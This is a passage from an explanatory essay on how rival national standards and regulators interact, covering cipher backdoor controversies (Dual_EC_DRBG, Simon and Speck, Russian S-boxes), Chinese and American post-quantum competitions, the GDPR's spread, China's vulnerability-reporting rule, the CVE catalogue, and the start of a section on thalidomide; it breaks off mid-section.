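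On the third question, who suffers from a failure, the policy went most clearly wrong. It was supposed to expose only foreigners, but it also exposed people who had never used an export product. GEA-1 created a similar problem. None of the 100 mobile operators in one survey still used it, but an attacker with a fake base station could make a phone switch to it. If the operator relied on an old form of authentication, the attacker could then recover the key from an earlier session, even one encrypted with a stronger cipher.

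Foreign competition helped change American policy, though it was not the only cause. In 1998 an advisory committee to the president cited Brokat's success and called the harm to American industry "palpable". A 1999 U.S. Senate bill would have allowed exports of strong encryption as soon as foreign products matched it. The bill never passed, but in September, three months after the survey by Hoffman and colleagues, the administration announced that it would relax the controls itself. The administration also faced pressure at home. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes lawsuits arguing that the controls violated freedom of speech, and American software companies had lobbied against them for years. The new rules took effect in January 2000. Companies still had to submit products for review before selling them abroad, and the government kept its power to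 review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern", according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report*.

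## Rival national ciphers and who checks them

While the US government was relaxing its export controls, it was also looking for a new cipher to replace its own, DES. DES had a 56-bit key, and in 1998 a campaign group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, built a machine for under $250,000 that found such a key in 56 hours. Many cryptographers had never trusted DES. IBM designed it in the 1970s with help from the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes for the US government, and neither explained how they had chosen its lookup tables, so outsiders suspected a trapdoor for years. In 1990 two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a new method of attack, and DES turned out to resist it unusually well because of those tables. IBM later admitted that its designers had known the method since 1974 and had kept quiet at the NSA's request.

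### The open competition for AES

In 1997 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American civilian standards, invited anyone in the world to propose a successor, to be called the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Entrants had to publish their whole design, explain their choices and let anyone use the design for free if it won. Fifteen candidates from a dozen countries qualified.

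The entrants did much of the checking themselves, since each gained by breaking the others' ciphers. A group that included designers of two rival candidates broke Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's candidate, within hours of its presentation in August 1998. In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, although three of the other four finalists were American. The NSA approved Rijndael for top-secret documents in 2003. An attack published in 2011 was only about four times faster than trying every 128-bit key, which makes no practical difference.

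AES is stronger evidence about rivalry between designers than about rivalry between blocs. No candidate came from China or Russia, and the American government had little reason to fear a Belgian cipher whose full design it could inspect.

### A generator with room for a hidden key

Encryption keys come from random number generators, so anyone who can predict a generator's output can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published four approved generators, one of which, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It uses points on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points that can be added together. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result. The standard fixes two points, P and Q, and the generator keeps a secret number, s.

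1. The generator computes sQ and takes the point's first coordinate, which has 256 bits. It drops 16 of them and outputs the other 240.
2. It then computes sP, and the first coordinate of that point becomes the next secret number.
3. An eavesdropper who sees the output can try all 65,536 values of the missing bits to recover sQ, and use later output to discard the wrong guesses.
4. Suppose the eavesdropper also knows a number d for which P = dQ. Multiplying sQ by d gives sP, and therefore the next secret number. Every later output follows from it.

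Nobody could calculate d from the published points, but whoever chose them could have picked d first and derived Q from it. The standard did not explain where Q came from.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft described this possibility in a short talk at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They did not accuse anyone of planting a backdoor, because no one could tell from the standard whether the NSA knew d. The generator was also slow, and researchers had already found that its output was slightly biased, but NIST kept it. The security company RSA had made it the default in a widely used software library in 2004, and Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where national delegations vote on standards, had also adopted it.

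In September 2013, newspapers reported on documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA. According to *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (Bernstein and Lange, 2016), the reports revealed a $250 million-a-year programme meant, among other things, to "insert vulnerabilities" into systems, and gave Dual_EC_DRBG as an example. NIST advised against using the generator that month and removed it from its recommendations in 2014. Outside reviewers had found the problem about a year after NIST published the standard, but nobody with authority acted on it for another six years, until the leak.

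Juniper Networks, an American company, put the generator into its firewalls in 2008, with its own value of Q. Its engineers meant to feed the output into a second generator, which would have hidden it from eavesdroppers, but a programming error skipped that step. In 2012 intruders got into Juniper's source code and replaced its Q with theirs. If they knew the matching d, they could decrypt traffic that customers sent through the firewalls' private networks. Juniper discovered the change only in December 2015. In 2021 Bloomberg reported that people involved in the company's investigation blamed a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. As with export-grade keys, others could exploit a weakness that might have served one government.

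### Why ISO refused the NSA's next ciphers

The NSA published two new ciphers, Simon and Speck, in June 2013, three months before those newspaper reports. They suit cheap devices with little computing power, such as sensors. The American delegation proposed the ciphers for an ISO standard, but according to Reuters, experts from Germany, Japan, Israel and elsewhere feared that the NSA was promoting them because it knew how to break them.

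The delegates also had technical objections. The NSA had first published the ciphers with hardly any explanation of its design choices and without its own security analysis. The smallest version of Speck had only a 64-bit key. Other lightweight ciphers already did the same job, so ISO did not obviously need more. In response, the NSA dropped the weakest versions in 2017 and published notes on the design. Tomer Ashur, a cryptographer in the Belgian delegation, considered the NSA's answers inadequate. ISO cancelled the project in April 2018.

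When the delegates rejected the ciphers, nobody had published an attack on the full version of either, so the decision may have deprived users of a good, fast cipher. Google had planned to use Speck to encrypt storage on cheap Android phones whose processors were too slow for AES. It dropped the plan and built an alternative, Adiantum, from components that researchers had already studied. A different ISO committee still approved both ciphers for radio-frequency tags later in 2018.

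Most of the resistance came from America's own partners, so it required delegations that could vote no, but not a division into blocs. The NSA's reputation also mattered. After Dual_EC_DRBG, the delegates expected the agency to prove that its ciphers were safe, whereas earlier they might have waited for someone to prove them unsafe.

### The table in two Russian standards

Russia's security service, the FSB, helped design the cipher Kuznyechik and the hash function Streebog, which condenses a file into a short fingerprint. Both use the same lookup table, which replaces each of the 256 possible values of a byte with another. The designers published the table and told foreign researchers they had picked it at random and checked that it had certain desirable properties.

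Alex Biryukov, Léo Perrin and Aleksei Udovenko, then at the University of Luxembourg, showed in 2016 that the table had a hidden structure. In 2019 Perrin found a much simpler description of it. Apart from a few special values, the table maps each of 16 algebraically defined groups of 15 inputs to an equally regular group of outputs. There are about 2¹⁶⁸⁴ possible tables of this size, and by Perrin's count only about 2⁸³ have this structure. The chance of picking one of them at random is about 1 in 2¹⁶⁰¹, so the designers' account can't be right unless their method of choosing at random favoured such tables.

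The structure is not necessarily a backdoor. Designers sometimes choose a regular table because it needs a smaller circuit, and nobody has found an attack that exploits this one. But the Russian designers did not give that reason, so cryptographers have to wonder what else influenced the choice.

ISO adopted Streebog in 2018, even though the Luxembourg group had already published its first results on the design. It rejected Simon and Speck the same year. The Russian and American governments had both let outsiders see their designs, and both had said little about the reasons behind them. The delegations were much harder on the American agency, perhaps because a scandal had given them a reason to examine its designs closely.

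### WAPI and ZUC

Researchers broke WEP, the original Wi-Fi encryption method, in 2001, so China had good reason to want better encryption for wireless networks. In 2003 the government announced that every Wi-Fi device sold in China would have to support a Chinese standard, WAPI. Its cipher was secret, and foreign manufacturers could obtain it only by working with a few approved Chinese companies, some of which were their competitors. Three members of the US cabinet protested, Intel said it would not meet the deadline, and in April 2004 China postponed the requirement indefinitely.

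China published WAPI's cipher in January 2006. Two months later ISO's members rejected WAPI in favour of a competing standard from the American-based engineering body that had developed Wi-Fi. But researchers in many countries analysed the published cipher, and in 2021 it became part of an ISO standard under its new name, SM4, according to the Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards' *Introduction to Next-generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program (NGCC)* (2026). WAPI survived because Chinese regulators, from 2009, approved phones with Wi-Fi if they also supported WAPI. This extended the standard's reach but gave foreign researchers no new reason to trust it.

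ZUC is a Chinese cipher for 4G phones. China wanted a domestic cipher for its own networks, but phones have to work abroad, so ZUC's designers needed approval from 3GPP, the international body that writes mobile standards. European experts reviewed the cipher first, two academic teams examined it under contract, and in 2010 the designers opened it to public review.

Outsiders soon found flaws in ZUC and a companion algorithm. ZUC mixes a secret key with a public number that changes with each message, giving each one a new stream of random-looking bits. In the 2010 version, the mixing could lose information, so two different public numbers could produce the same stream. An eavesdropper can combine two messages encrypted with the same stream so that the encryption cancels out. Hongjun Wu and colleagues in Singapore found that the simplest form of their attack worked on about one key in 43,000.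 Researchers at the French government's cybersecurity agency found a separate way to forge messages in the companion algorithm. The designers corrected both problems in January 2011, before ZUC entered the 4G standard.

A cipher meant only for China might never have been reviewed this way. This one needed the review to enter the foreign market, whereas China had used access to its own market to avoid such a review of WAPI.

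### The seeds of the American curves

Distrust can also fall on a sound standard. In 2000 NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures. The main ones have the form

y² = x³ − 3x + b,

where the choice of b determines the curve. To show that nobody had picked b for a hidden purpose, the standard derived it from a seed, an arbitrary string of bits, by passing the seed through a hash function. But the NSA had supplied the seeds without explaining them, as Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts. The agency could have tried one seed after another until it got a curve with a weakness that only it knew about. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, considers the suspicion reasonable, since the NSA did put a backdoor into Dual_EC_DRBG.

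The answer mattered because these curves protect much of the web. A German-led group had published its own curves in 2005, with seeds taken from the digits of π and e. According to a story among cryptographers, an NSA employee had made the American seeds by hashing a joke about a raise for himself and a colleague, and had then forgotten the wording.

In October 2026 an Anthropic team using its model Claude found that the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started with the time on the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the result with a separate program. The seed of the most widely used curve, P-256, goes back to 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

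The finding limits how much the NSA could have manipulated the choice of curves. Even if the agency had been free to choose any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable curves that each second produced, it would have had about a billion (2³⁰) options. The most detailed proposal for how it might have cheated required 2⁷⁰, a trillion times as many. This makes a backdoor much less plausible. About half of the seeds that qualified never appeared in the standard, and this remains unexplained.

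Valsorda would now recommend the NIST curves over Curve25519, a popular competitor designed by Daniel Bernstein, who had helped develop that proposal. The NSA could have prevented most of the argument by publishing about six timestamps with the seeds.

### Two processes for post-quantum encryption

A large quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Nobody has built one, but someone could record messages now and decrypt them later, so governments want replacements early. NIST began another open competition in 2016 and published the first resulting standards in August 2024. The main ones are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures.

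Chinese researchers took part in the US competition for post-quantum cryptography standards. In *PQC in China and the development of PQC in Tongsuo*, Yuchen Wang names Jintai Ding, of Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University (XJTLU), as a co-inventor of ML-KEM and of the signature finalist Rainbow. Ding's team also broke several other candidates, according to XJTLU's *Research Output*. In 2022 the Belgian researcher Ward Beullens broke a version of Rainbow in a weekend on a laptop. The same year, two researchers in Belgium took about an hour to break SIKE, which had survived almost five years of public review.

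China nevertheless decided to choose its own standards and announced a competition on 5 February 2025. Guilin Wang (2025) reported this on NIST's mailing list within two days. The organisers asked for comments on the rules, took proposals from October 2025 and encouraged international cooperation. China expects to have standards within three years, according to CSO Online's *Beijing wants its own quantum-resistant encryption standards rather than adopt NIST's* (2026), while most of the world is already moving to the American ones.

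China published 119 proposals in September 2026. In *NGCC Round 1*, Ivezic (2026) counted 104 public findings from the first three days. An AI-assisted search found software bugs on the first day, and other researchers broke five designs outright on the second. After two months, researchers at Ding's university and at Tampere University in Finland had compiled 556 findings, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). They credited Chinese AI models with helping to find 63, of which they rated 25 critical. These totals don't show how many designs are unsafe, since one design can have several bugs and programmers can fix a bug without changing the cipher.

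The process is more open than WAPI was, but the Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards reserves the right to modify the winning algorithms and their implementations. This condition appears in the Chinese text of its slides but not in the English. NIST also changed ML-KEM after selecting it, but it published a draft and took comments before finalizing the standard. If China makes its changes without another public round, the final standard will differ from what reviewers checked.

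The American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA both rely on module lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions with extra algebraic structure that makes them faster to use. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. If designers lengthened the keys in a certain way, the work needed to break them would grow far more slowly than cryptographers had believed. At the key sizes in use, the algorithm needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are themselves far from feasible, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concluded that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography.

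Experts in both countries drew similar lessons. Wang Anyu, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Chinese state television that the attack posed no practical threat but that the foundations of the main American standards were less solid than people had thought. The report, which China National Radio (2026) republished, added that a Tsinghua team had designed a scheme without the extra structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group expects better versions of the attack soon and wants NIST and other bodies to standardise more varied designs, even if some are less efficient. It still advises organisations to keep adopting the current standards, because large quantum computers would break the encryption now in use much more easily than those standards. AsiaOne reported that on 2 December companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft urged organisations to move faster.

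By early December 2026, the American standards were in use, while the Chinese candidates were still in their first round, with no date for choosing the winners.

### When a rival adds a reviewer

A second cipher standard adds protection only if it fails independently of the first, and the benefit depends on how people use the two. Suppose each of two ciphers has an independent 5 percent chance of failing within ten years. If everyone encrypts with both at once, the chance of losing protection is 0.25 percent, because an attacker must break both. If each bloc uses only its own cipher, the chance that at least one bloc loses protection is 9.75 percent, compared with 5 percent if they shared one cipher, but the chance that both lose it falls from 5 percent to 0.25 percent. Two national ciphers built on module lattices would not reduce the risk of joint failure this way, because a single mathematical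 discovery could break both.

The worst arrangement may be a device, perhaps a phone sold in both markets, that supports both ciphers and accepts whichever one the other device proposes. If an attacker can steer the choice, as in the attacks on old export modes, the phone is exposed as soon as either cipher fails. The group that assessed Anthropic's results recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics. Rival blocs could also combine their ciphers if each trusted the other's enough to include it.

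More designs also need more reviewers, and review can take decades. Classic McEliece, an alternative that does not use lattices, is based on an idea from 1978, yet in October 2026 *Beyond LWE* reported that researchers were still revising their estimates of the computing resources that new attacks on it would need. The paper found no practical break, but suggested analysing a different scheme first, in line with advice from Germany's cybersecurity agency. Since a design this old still needs review, the 119 new ones will occupy specialists for years.

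AI may ease the shortage. PostQuantum.com's *Quantum Security & PQC* describes a 2026 AI-assisted attack on the mathematics of HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was still considering, and says such work costs roughly $100,000 and takes about a week. Cheaper analysis makes it easier to check a rival's cipher as well as one's own, if the rival publishes it.

Foreign experts also need a reason to examine another country's ciphers. They studied ZUC because it was going into phones everywhere, and they have studied the Chinese candidates partly because the organisers invited them and the same specialists had worked on NIST's competition. A deeper split would weaken those ties. If Chinese ciphers ran only in China, foreign cryptographers would have less to gain from examining them, and a Chinese researcher might hesitate to publish a flaw in a national standard.

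It is also unclear how much distrust of the United States influenced China's decision. The Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards officially cites the quantum threat, new technologies and a wish for more varied algorithms, and does not mention the NSA. Rivalry's influence is much easier to trace in the vote on Simon and Speck, where delegates openly cited the NSA's record.

The closest AI equivalent to these outside reviews is a government institute that tests a rival's models, but its job is harder in one respect. A cipher's published description specifies everything the cipher does, so Perrin could find the pattern in Russia's table from the table alone. A tester can download a model's parameters and experiment on them, but nobody can yet tell how the model will behave just by reading them.

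## Privacy law and the reporting of software flaws

People in every bloc use many of the same websites and programs, so one government's internet rules can help or harm people elsewhere. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the standard example of a strict rule that spread abroad. A Chinese rule on reporting software flaws could instead harm people abroad, because it may give Chinese intelligence agencies early knowledge of weaknesses in programs used worldwide.

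### What other countries took from the GDPR

The GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018. It covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. A company needs a legal ground, such as the person's consent, to use this data, and people can ask the company to show, correct or delete their data. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law also applies to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU.

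Other governments had a practical reason to copy the GDPR. Companies can send personal data freely from the EU to a foreign country only if the European Commission has decided that the country protects it adequately. Japan won such a decision in 2019, partly by adding stricter rules that apply only to data from Europe. Brazil passed a law modelled on the GDPR in 2018. In the United States, more than half of the states had proposed broad privacy bills or set up task forces by August 2019, but *Catalyzing Privacy Law* (Chander, Kaminski and McGeveran, 2019) concluded that the GDPR was mostly not the model. California's own privacy law was a competing model.

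In August 2021 China passed its Personal Information Protection Law, which borrows heavily from the GDPR. Like the GDPR, it requires companies to have a legal ground for using personal data, gives people rights over their data, and applies to foreign companies that serve people in the country. It is stricter in some ways, with fines of up to 5 percent of turnover and no equivalent of the "legitimate interests" ground, which lets European companies use some data without consent. In 2022 the Chinese internet regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) under this and two other laws, more than any GDPR fine up to then.

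China's privacy law limits the state far less than the GDPR does. Europe exempts national security from the GDPR and has separate rules for the police, but independent authorities supervise most public bodies there, and people can take them to court. Chinese government bodies may use personal data without consent to carry out their legal duties, and they need not tell people if doing so would interfere with those duties. No independent authority supervises them. The main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, is part of the party and government apparatus it would have to restrain.

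The EU has never recognised China's data protection as adequate, so access to European data explains little of China's copying of the GDPR. Chinese leaders had domestic reasons, because leaks and fraud had angered the public and the government was tightening its control over large technology companies. The GDPR gave Chinese drafters a tested set of rules for companies, and they could leave out the parts that would have constrained the government.

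### Whether Americans got the same protection

The Brussels effect is also supposed to work without any new foreign laws, because firms find one system cheaper than two. Google and Facebook seemed to confirm this in 2018, when they announced new privacy terms for users worldwide. In *Cost-Based California Effects*, Frankenreiter (2022) tested whether other companies had done the same. The study, titled *The Missing "California Effect" in Data Privacy Law* in an earlier version, found that they generally had not.

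Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 693 websites about once a week from November 2017 to October 2019. 357 were popular sites in the United States, and the other 336 were German and British sites used mostly for comparison. A privacy policy doesn't prove what a company does with data, but a company that breaks its own policy risks legal action in both America and Europe.

Many American sites changed their privacy policies in response to the GDPR. Between April and July 2018, half of them added at least 10 percent new text to the policies they showed Americans, compared with about 6 percent of sites over the previous winter. But the new text often didn't benefit Americans. Pinterest described a right to have data deleted but limited it to European users. Amazon rewrote its European policies and didn't change its American one.

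To find out who benefited, Frankenreiter used hand-coded policies from 246 randomly chosen sites. The coders looked for nine things the GDPR requires, such as telling people they can have their data erased. The table gives the results for October 2018.

| Sites and users | Average number of requirements met, out of nine | Share of sites that met more than half |
|---|---|---|
| European sites | 6.1 | 76% |
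| American sites, for European users | 3.0 | 35% |
| American sites, for American users | 1.2 | 7% |

Americans gained a little. Of the 150 American sites in this sample, 44 gave them more protection than in April and 10 gave them less. But 58 promised Europeans more than they promised Americans.

Frankenreiter also checked whether cost explained why some sites treated everyone alike. If it did, equal treatment should have been more common among sites with many European visitors and among small sites, which have fewer users over whom to spread the expense of a second system. Among the 70 American sites that had strengthened their policies, the share of European visitors made no significant difference, and large sites were more likely than small ones to include Americans. Dating and adult sites were also more likely to include them, probably because their customers value discretion. A sample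 of 70 could easily miss a modest effect of European traffic, but the result for size is the opposite of what we would expect if cost were the reason. Frankenreiter suggests that the largest companies may have wanted to reassure customers, or to persuade American politicians that a privacy law was unnecessary.

Counting sites understates the GDPR's reach, because four of the five largest online services applied their new policies worldwide. The study also could not detect changes that never appeared in a policy. Christian Peukert and colleagues found that websites cut back on third-party services after May 2018 even where the GDPR did not apply. Building a different website for each region takes more work than adding a sentence to a policy that reserves a right for Europeans.

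Companies can also take back what they give voluntarily. In April 2018 Airbnb told all users in its American policy that they could have their personal information erased. From January 2019 it offered full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions". Still, people who like the GDPR may not want a stronger Brussels effect in general. As Frankenreiter noted in ProMarket, the same cost pressure could lead a company to apply one country's censorship everywhere.

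### Europe's plan to loosen the GDPR

The EU is considering relaxing the rule that others copied. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. It would have narrowed the definition of personal data, made it easier to train AI on such data and reduced the number of cookie banners. The campaign group noyb called it "the biggest attack on privacy rights in years", according to Agence Europe's *'omnibus' simplification package marks start of long battle over EU's digital framework*.

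The member states rejected the narrower definition. Their negotiating position, announced on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), would still let companies train AI on sensitive data under new safeguards. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported that the position would also drop the consent requirement for some cookies, such as those that measure a site's audience. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) summarized the position as more AI training and less data protection. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) had made the opposite complaint, that the Council was leaving too much to the regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary.

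None of these changes is law yet. By late November 2026, the Council, the Commission and the European Parliament had not begun joint negotiations (Duball, 2026, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*). Michael McGrath, the responsible commissioner, hoped that Parliament would settle its position in the first quarter of 2027, but a parliamentary adviser expected it to take longer. Members of Parliament had proposed more than 1,000 amendments on privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking*.

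The plan somewhat resembles a race to the bottom. An Irish minister said that the Council's version would "boost competitiveness and innovation", and the official summary in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* refers to a competitive advantage for responsible businesses. But neither mentions a laxer foreign rule that Europe has to match, and according to the summary, the standard of protection would stay the same at a lower cost. McGrath also cited competitiveness in defending new consumer and child-protection rules, calling them "part of Europe's competitive advantage" because they make people willing to use digital services. So far, the wish to compete has led to a proposal, and the member states have already removed one of its most far-reaching parts.

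### How researchers report flaws

A flaw in a popular program exposes everyone who runs it, whereas a company that mishandles data mostly harms the people the data describes. The damage from a flaw depends on who learns of it first. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the program's maker privately, the maker prepares a fix, and the two publish the details once users can install it. Attackers who learn of the flaw earlier can use it as a zero-day, so called because the maker has had no days to fix it.

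Each flaw also needs a name, so that one company's warning and another's fix clearly refer to the same flaw. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue provides one. MITRE, an American non-profit, has run the catalogue since 1999 with US government money. By 2023 nearly 300 organisations could assign CVE numbers, according to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Submitting a flaw is voluntary for both companies and researchers.

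Since September 2021, China has required companies that do business there to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) within 48 hours of discovering them. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a fix is available unless they coordinate with the maker and the ministry, and they may not publish code that shows how to exploit it. The 48-hour deadline still applied in 2026, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

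The government enforced the rule within months. In late November 2021, a researcher at Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component used in a huge number of programs, and followed ordinary coordinated disclosure by privately telling the foundation that maintains it. A month later, MIIT suspended Alibaba's cloud company from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently for not telling the ministry promptly, according to another Atlantic Council report.

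Waiting for a fix before publishing a flaw is normal everywhere. The danger in the Chinese rule is that the government learns of the flaw while users still have no defence. Cary and Del Rosso cite figures from the security company Mandiant showing that software makers took about nine days to fix a reported flaw in 2018 and 2019. At that pace, a government that received a report on the second day would have about a week to exploit the flaw.

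### Where the Chinese reports go

Cary and Del Rosso used regulations, procurement documents and membership lists to trace where the reports go. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology must pass them to the Ministry of Public Security and to CNCERT, a national team that responds to computer emergencies. CNCERT shares the contents of its own database with partner organisations, including a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, and Topsec, a military contractor linked to the hacking of the American health insurer Anthem.

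The intelligence ministry has a second source of flaws, a database with 151 partner companies. Cary and Del Rosso calculated from the membership conditions that these companies must together employ at least 1,190 researchers and hand over at least 1,955 flaws a year, including 141 critical ones. Nobody outside China knows how many flaws the companies actually submit.

The public seems to have lost access to information about flaws. From 2018 to 2020, CNCERT published in its database a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems, which run factories and power plants. In 2022 it published ten. If MIIT had been telling manufacturers about such flaws, they would have released fixes, and the details would have appeared in the database. One foreign company told the researchers that it reported flaws in its own products to MIIT, received no reports in return, and was getting far fewer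 reports from China than before.

This evidence shows that spies have access to the reports, but it doesn't show that they used any particular one. In 2022, Microsoft observed that Chinese hacking groups were using more zero-days and considered the rule a likely cause, though it had less than a year of data. The rule may also help Chinese defenders. If security companies can read the reports, they can learn to detect an attack before a fix exists.

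American agencies keep some flaws secret too. One of the NSA's hacking tools leaked in 2017, and attackers used it to build the WannaCry worm, which disrupted hospitals in Britain. But those agencies have to find or buy the flaws, whereas the Chinese rule requires every company it covers to report them to the government.

Cary and Del Rosso advise the United States not to copy China's rule, because the government could do little to protect private networks in the few days before a fix, and a central store of such information would attract foreign spies. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, moves slightly in China's direction. From September 2026, it requires flaws to be reported within 24 hours, but only if attackers are already exploiting them. American export rules also restrict the sharing of some security information, and the law firm Linklaters warned that multinationals would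 struggle to obey those rules while meeting the Chinese deadline.

### A shared catalogue and its backups

The voluntary system has a different weakness because it depends on one government's money. On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract to run the CVE catalogue would expire the next day. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which pays for the catalogue, extended the contract by 11 months at the last moment. If the catalogue had stopped, security teams in every country would have lost their common source of new CVE numbers.

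Members of the catalogue's board responded by announcing an independent foundation to run it, and a Luxembourg response team launched a decentralised numbering system. In May 2025 the EU's cybersecurity agency opened the European Vulnerability Database, which an EU law had ordered in 2022, before the scare gave users a better reason to want one. It lists the matching CVE numbers beside its own, which makes it a useful backup. MIIT's platform uses a naming system that matches no other public one, so outsiders could not easily match its entries to their own records even if they saw them.

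By late 2026 the number of reports had become a more immediate problem than money. The catalogue added about 40,000 flaws in 2024. FIRST, an association of response teams, had forecast 66,000 for 2026, and the total passed that in September, according to the security company DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026). AI tools that search code for flaws are one reason for the growth. People still have to check that each finding is real, describe which products it affects and get users to install the fix.

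The US government is responding in several ways. In August it was promoting Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses AI to help handle software flaws. Experts called its promises overblown but thought it could help organisations decide what to fix first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*). In September CISA published a plan to improve the catalogue's data. Critics said the plan neglected the problem of identifying the affected software, and that CISA had not released the baseline figures needed to measure progress (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). Some in Congress also want to write CISA's role into law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*). That could prevent another funding scare, but it would tie a catalogue used worldwide more closely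 to the US government.

Shared systems can survive a direct challenge if countries would lose enough by leaving them. In 2019 Huawei and Chinese state-owned telecoms companies proposed New IP, a new design for the protocols that carry data across the internet, to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Its backers considered the existing protocols unsuited to uses such as holograms and remote surgery. Critics feared that New IP would help governments identify users and cut them off. Western governments opposed it, and the engineers who maintain the existing protocols replied that they could extend those instead. The agency never adopted New IP, although its backers later reintroduced some of the ideas under other names. Chinese networks still use the same basic protocols as everyone else, because a network that can't reach the others is of little use.

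### Shared exposure without shared restraint

Outsiders could test the GDPR's influence because both the law and the companies' policies were public. China's flaw rule is also public, but its results are hidden. Only Chinese citizens with a Chinese phone number can use MIIT's database, and only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Cary and Del Rosso had to infer much of what happened from flaws that stopped appearing elsewhere.

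A website can give each visitor the privacy rights of the country they are in, but software makers usually ship the same code everywhere. A fix prompted by a report from Shanghai therefore also protects users in Chicago, and a flaw that the Chinese government keeps secret leaves Chinese users exposed too. The same is true of an AI model whose parameters anyone can download, because every copy has the same weaknesses.

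A government can gain an advantage by knowing about a software flaw before others do, so this shared exposure may not make rivals cooperate as they did when lax money-laundering rules abroad threatened the main financial centres. In 2017 the head of Qihoo 360, a large Chinese security company, called flaws "important strategic resources" that "should stay in China". The same year the government stopped Chinese researchers from attending foreign hacking contests, where they had won large prizes for finding flaws that manufacturers could then fix. The influence of rivalry is much easier to see in China's handling of software flaws than in its privacy law.

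American restrictions had a similar effect. An earlier Atlantic Council study, which Cary and Del Rosso summarise, found that some Chinese companies reported far fewer flaws after the United States put them on an export blacklist. This drop came before China's 48-hour rule existed. The blacklist was meant to limit what those companies could buy, but users of American software also lost some of the people who had been checking it for flaws.

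## Thalidomide and the value of a second regulator

A software flaw exposes users in every bloc at once, but a medicine harms only the people who take it and, sometimes, their children. A government that refuses a harmful drug others have allowed therefore limits the damage. Thalidomide, a sedative from the late 1950s, is the best-known case.

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957 as a safer alternative to barbiturates, sleeping pills that can kill in an overdose. Germans could at first buy it without a prescription, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) reports that companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe. But taken in early pregnancy, the drug can stop a baby's arms and legs from growing properly and damage the heart, eyes and ears. Grünenthal withdrew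 it in November 1961.

Neither the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nor East Germany approved thalidomide during those years. This created a natural experiment in which similar populations had very different access to the drug.

| Country | How people obtained thalidomide | Children born with defects |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | On sale from 1957 | about 5,000 |
| Britain | On prescription from 1958 | about 2,000 |
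| United States | Samples from doctors, or supplies from abroad | at least 17 |
| East Germany | Smuggled from West Germany | 12 to 80 |

These figures leave out miscarriages, which nobody could count. The worldwide total was at least 10,000 children, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*. The United States would have had about 7,000 affected children at Britain's per-capita rate and about 16,000 at West Germany's.

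### What the FDA asked for

A 1938 law required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it, but not that it worked. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could sell the drug. Reviewers could restart the 60 days by asking for more evidence, according to WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024). WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) counts only seven full-time and four part-time employees reviewing all new drugs.

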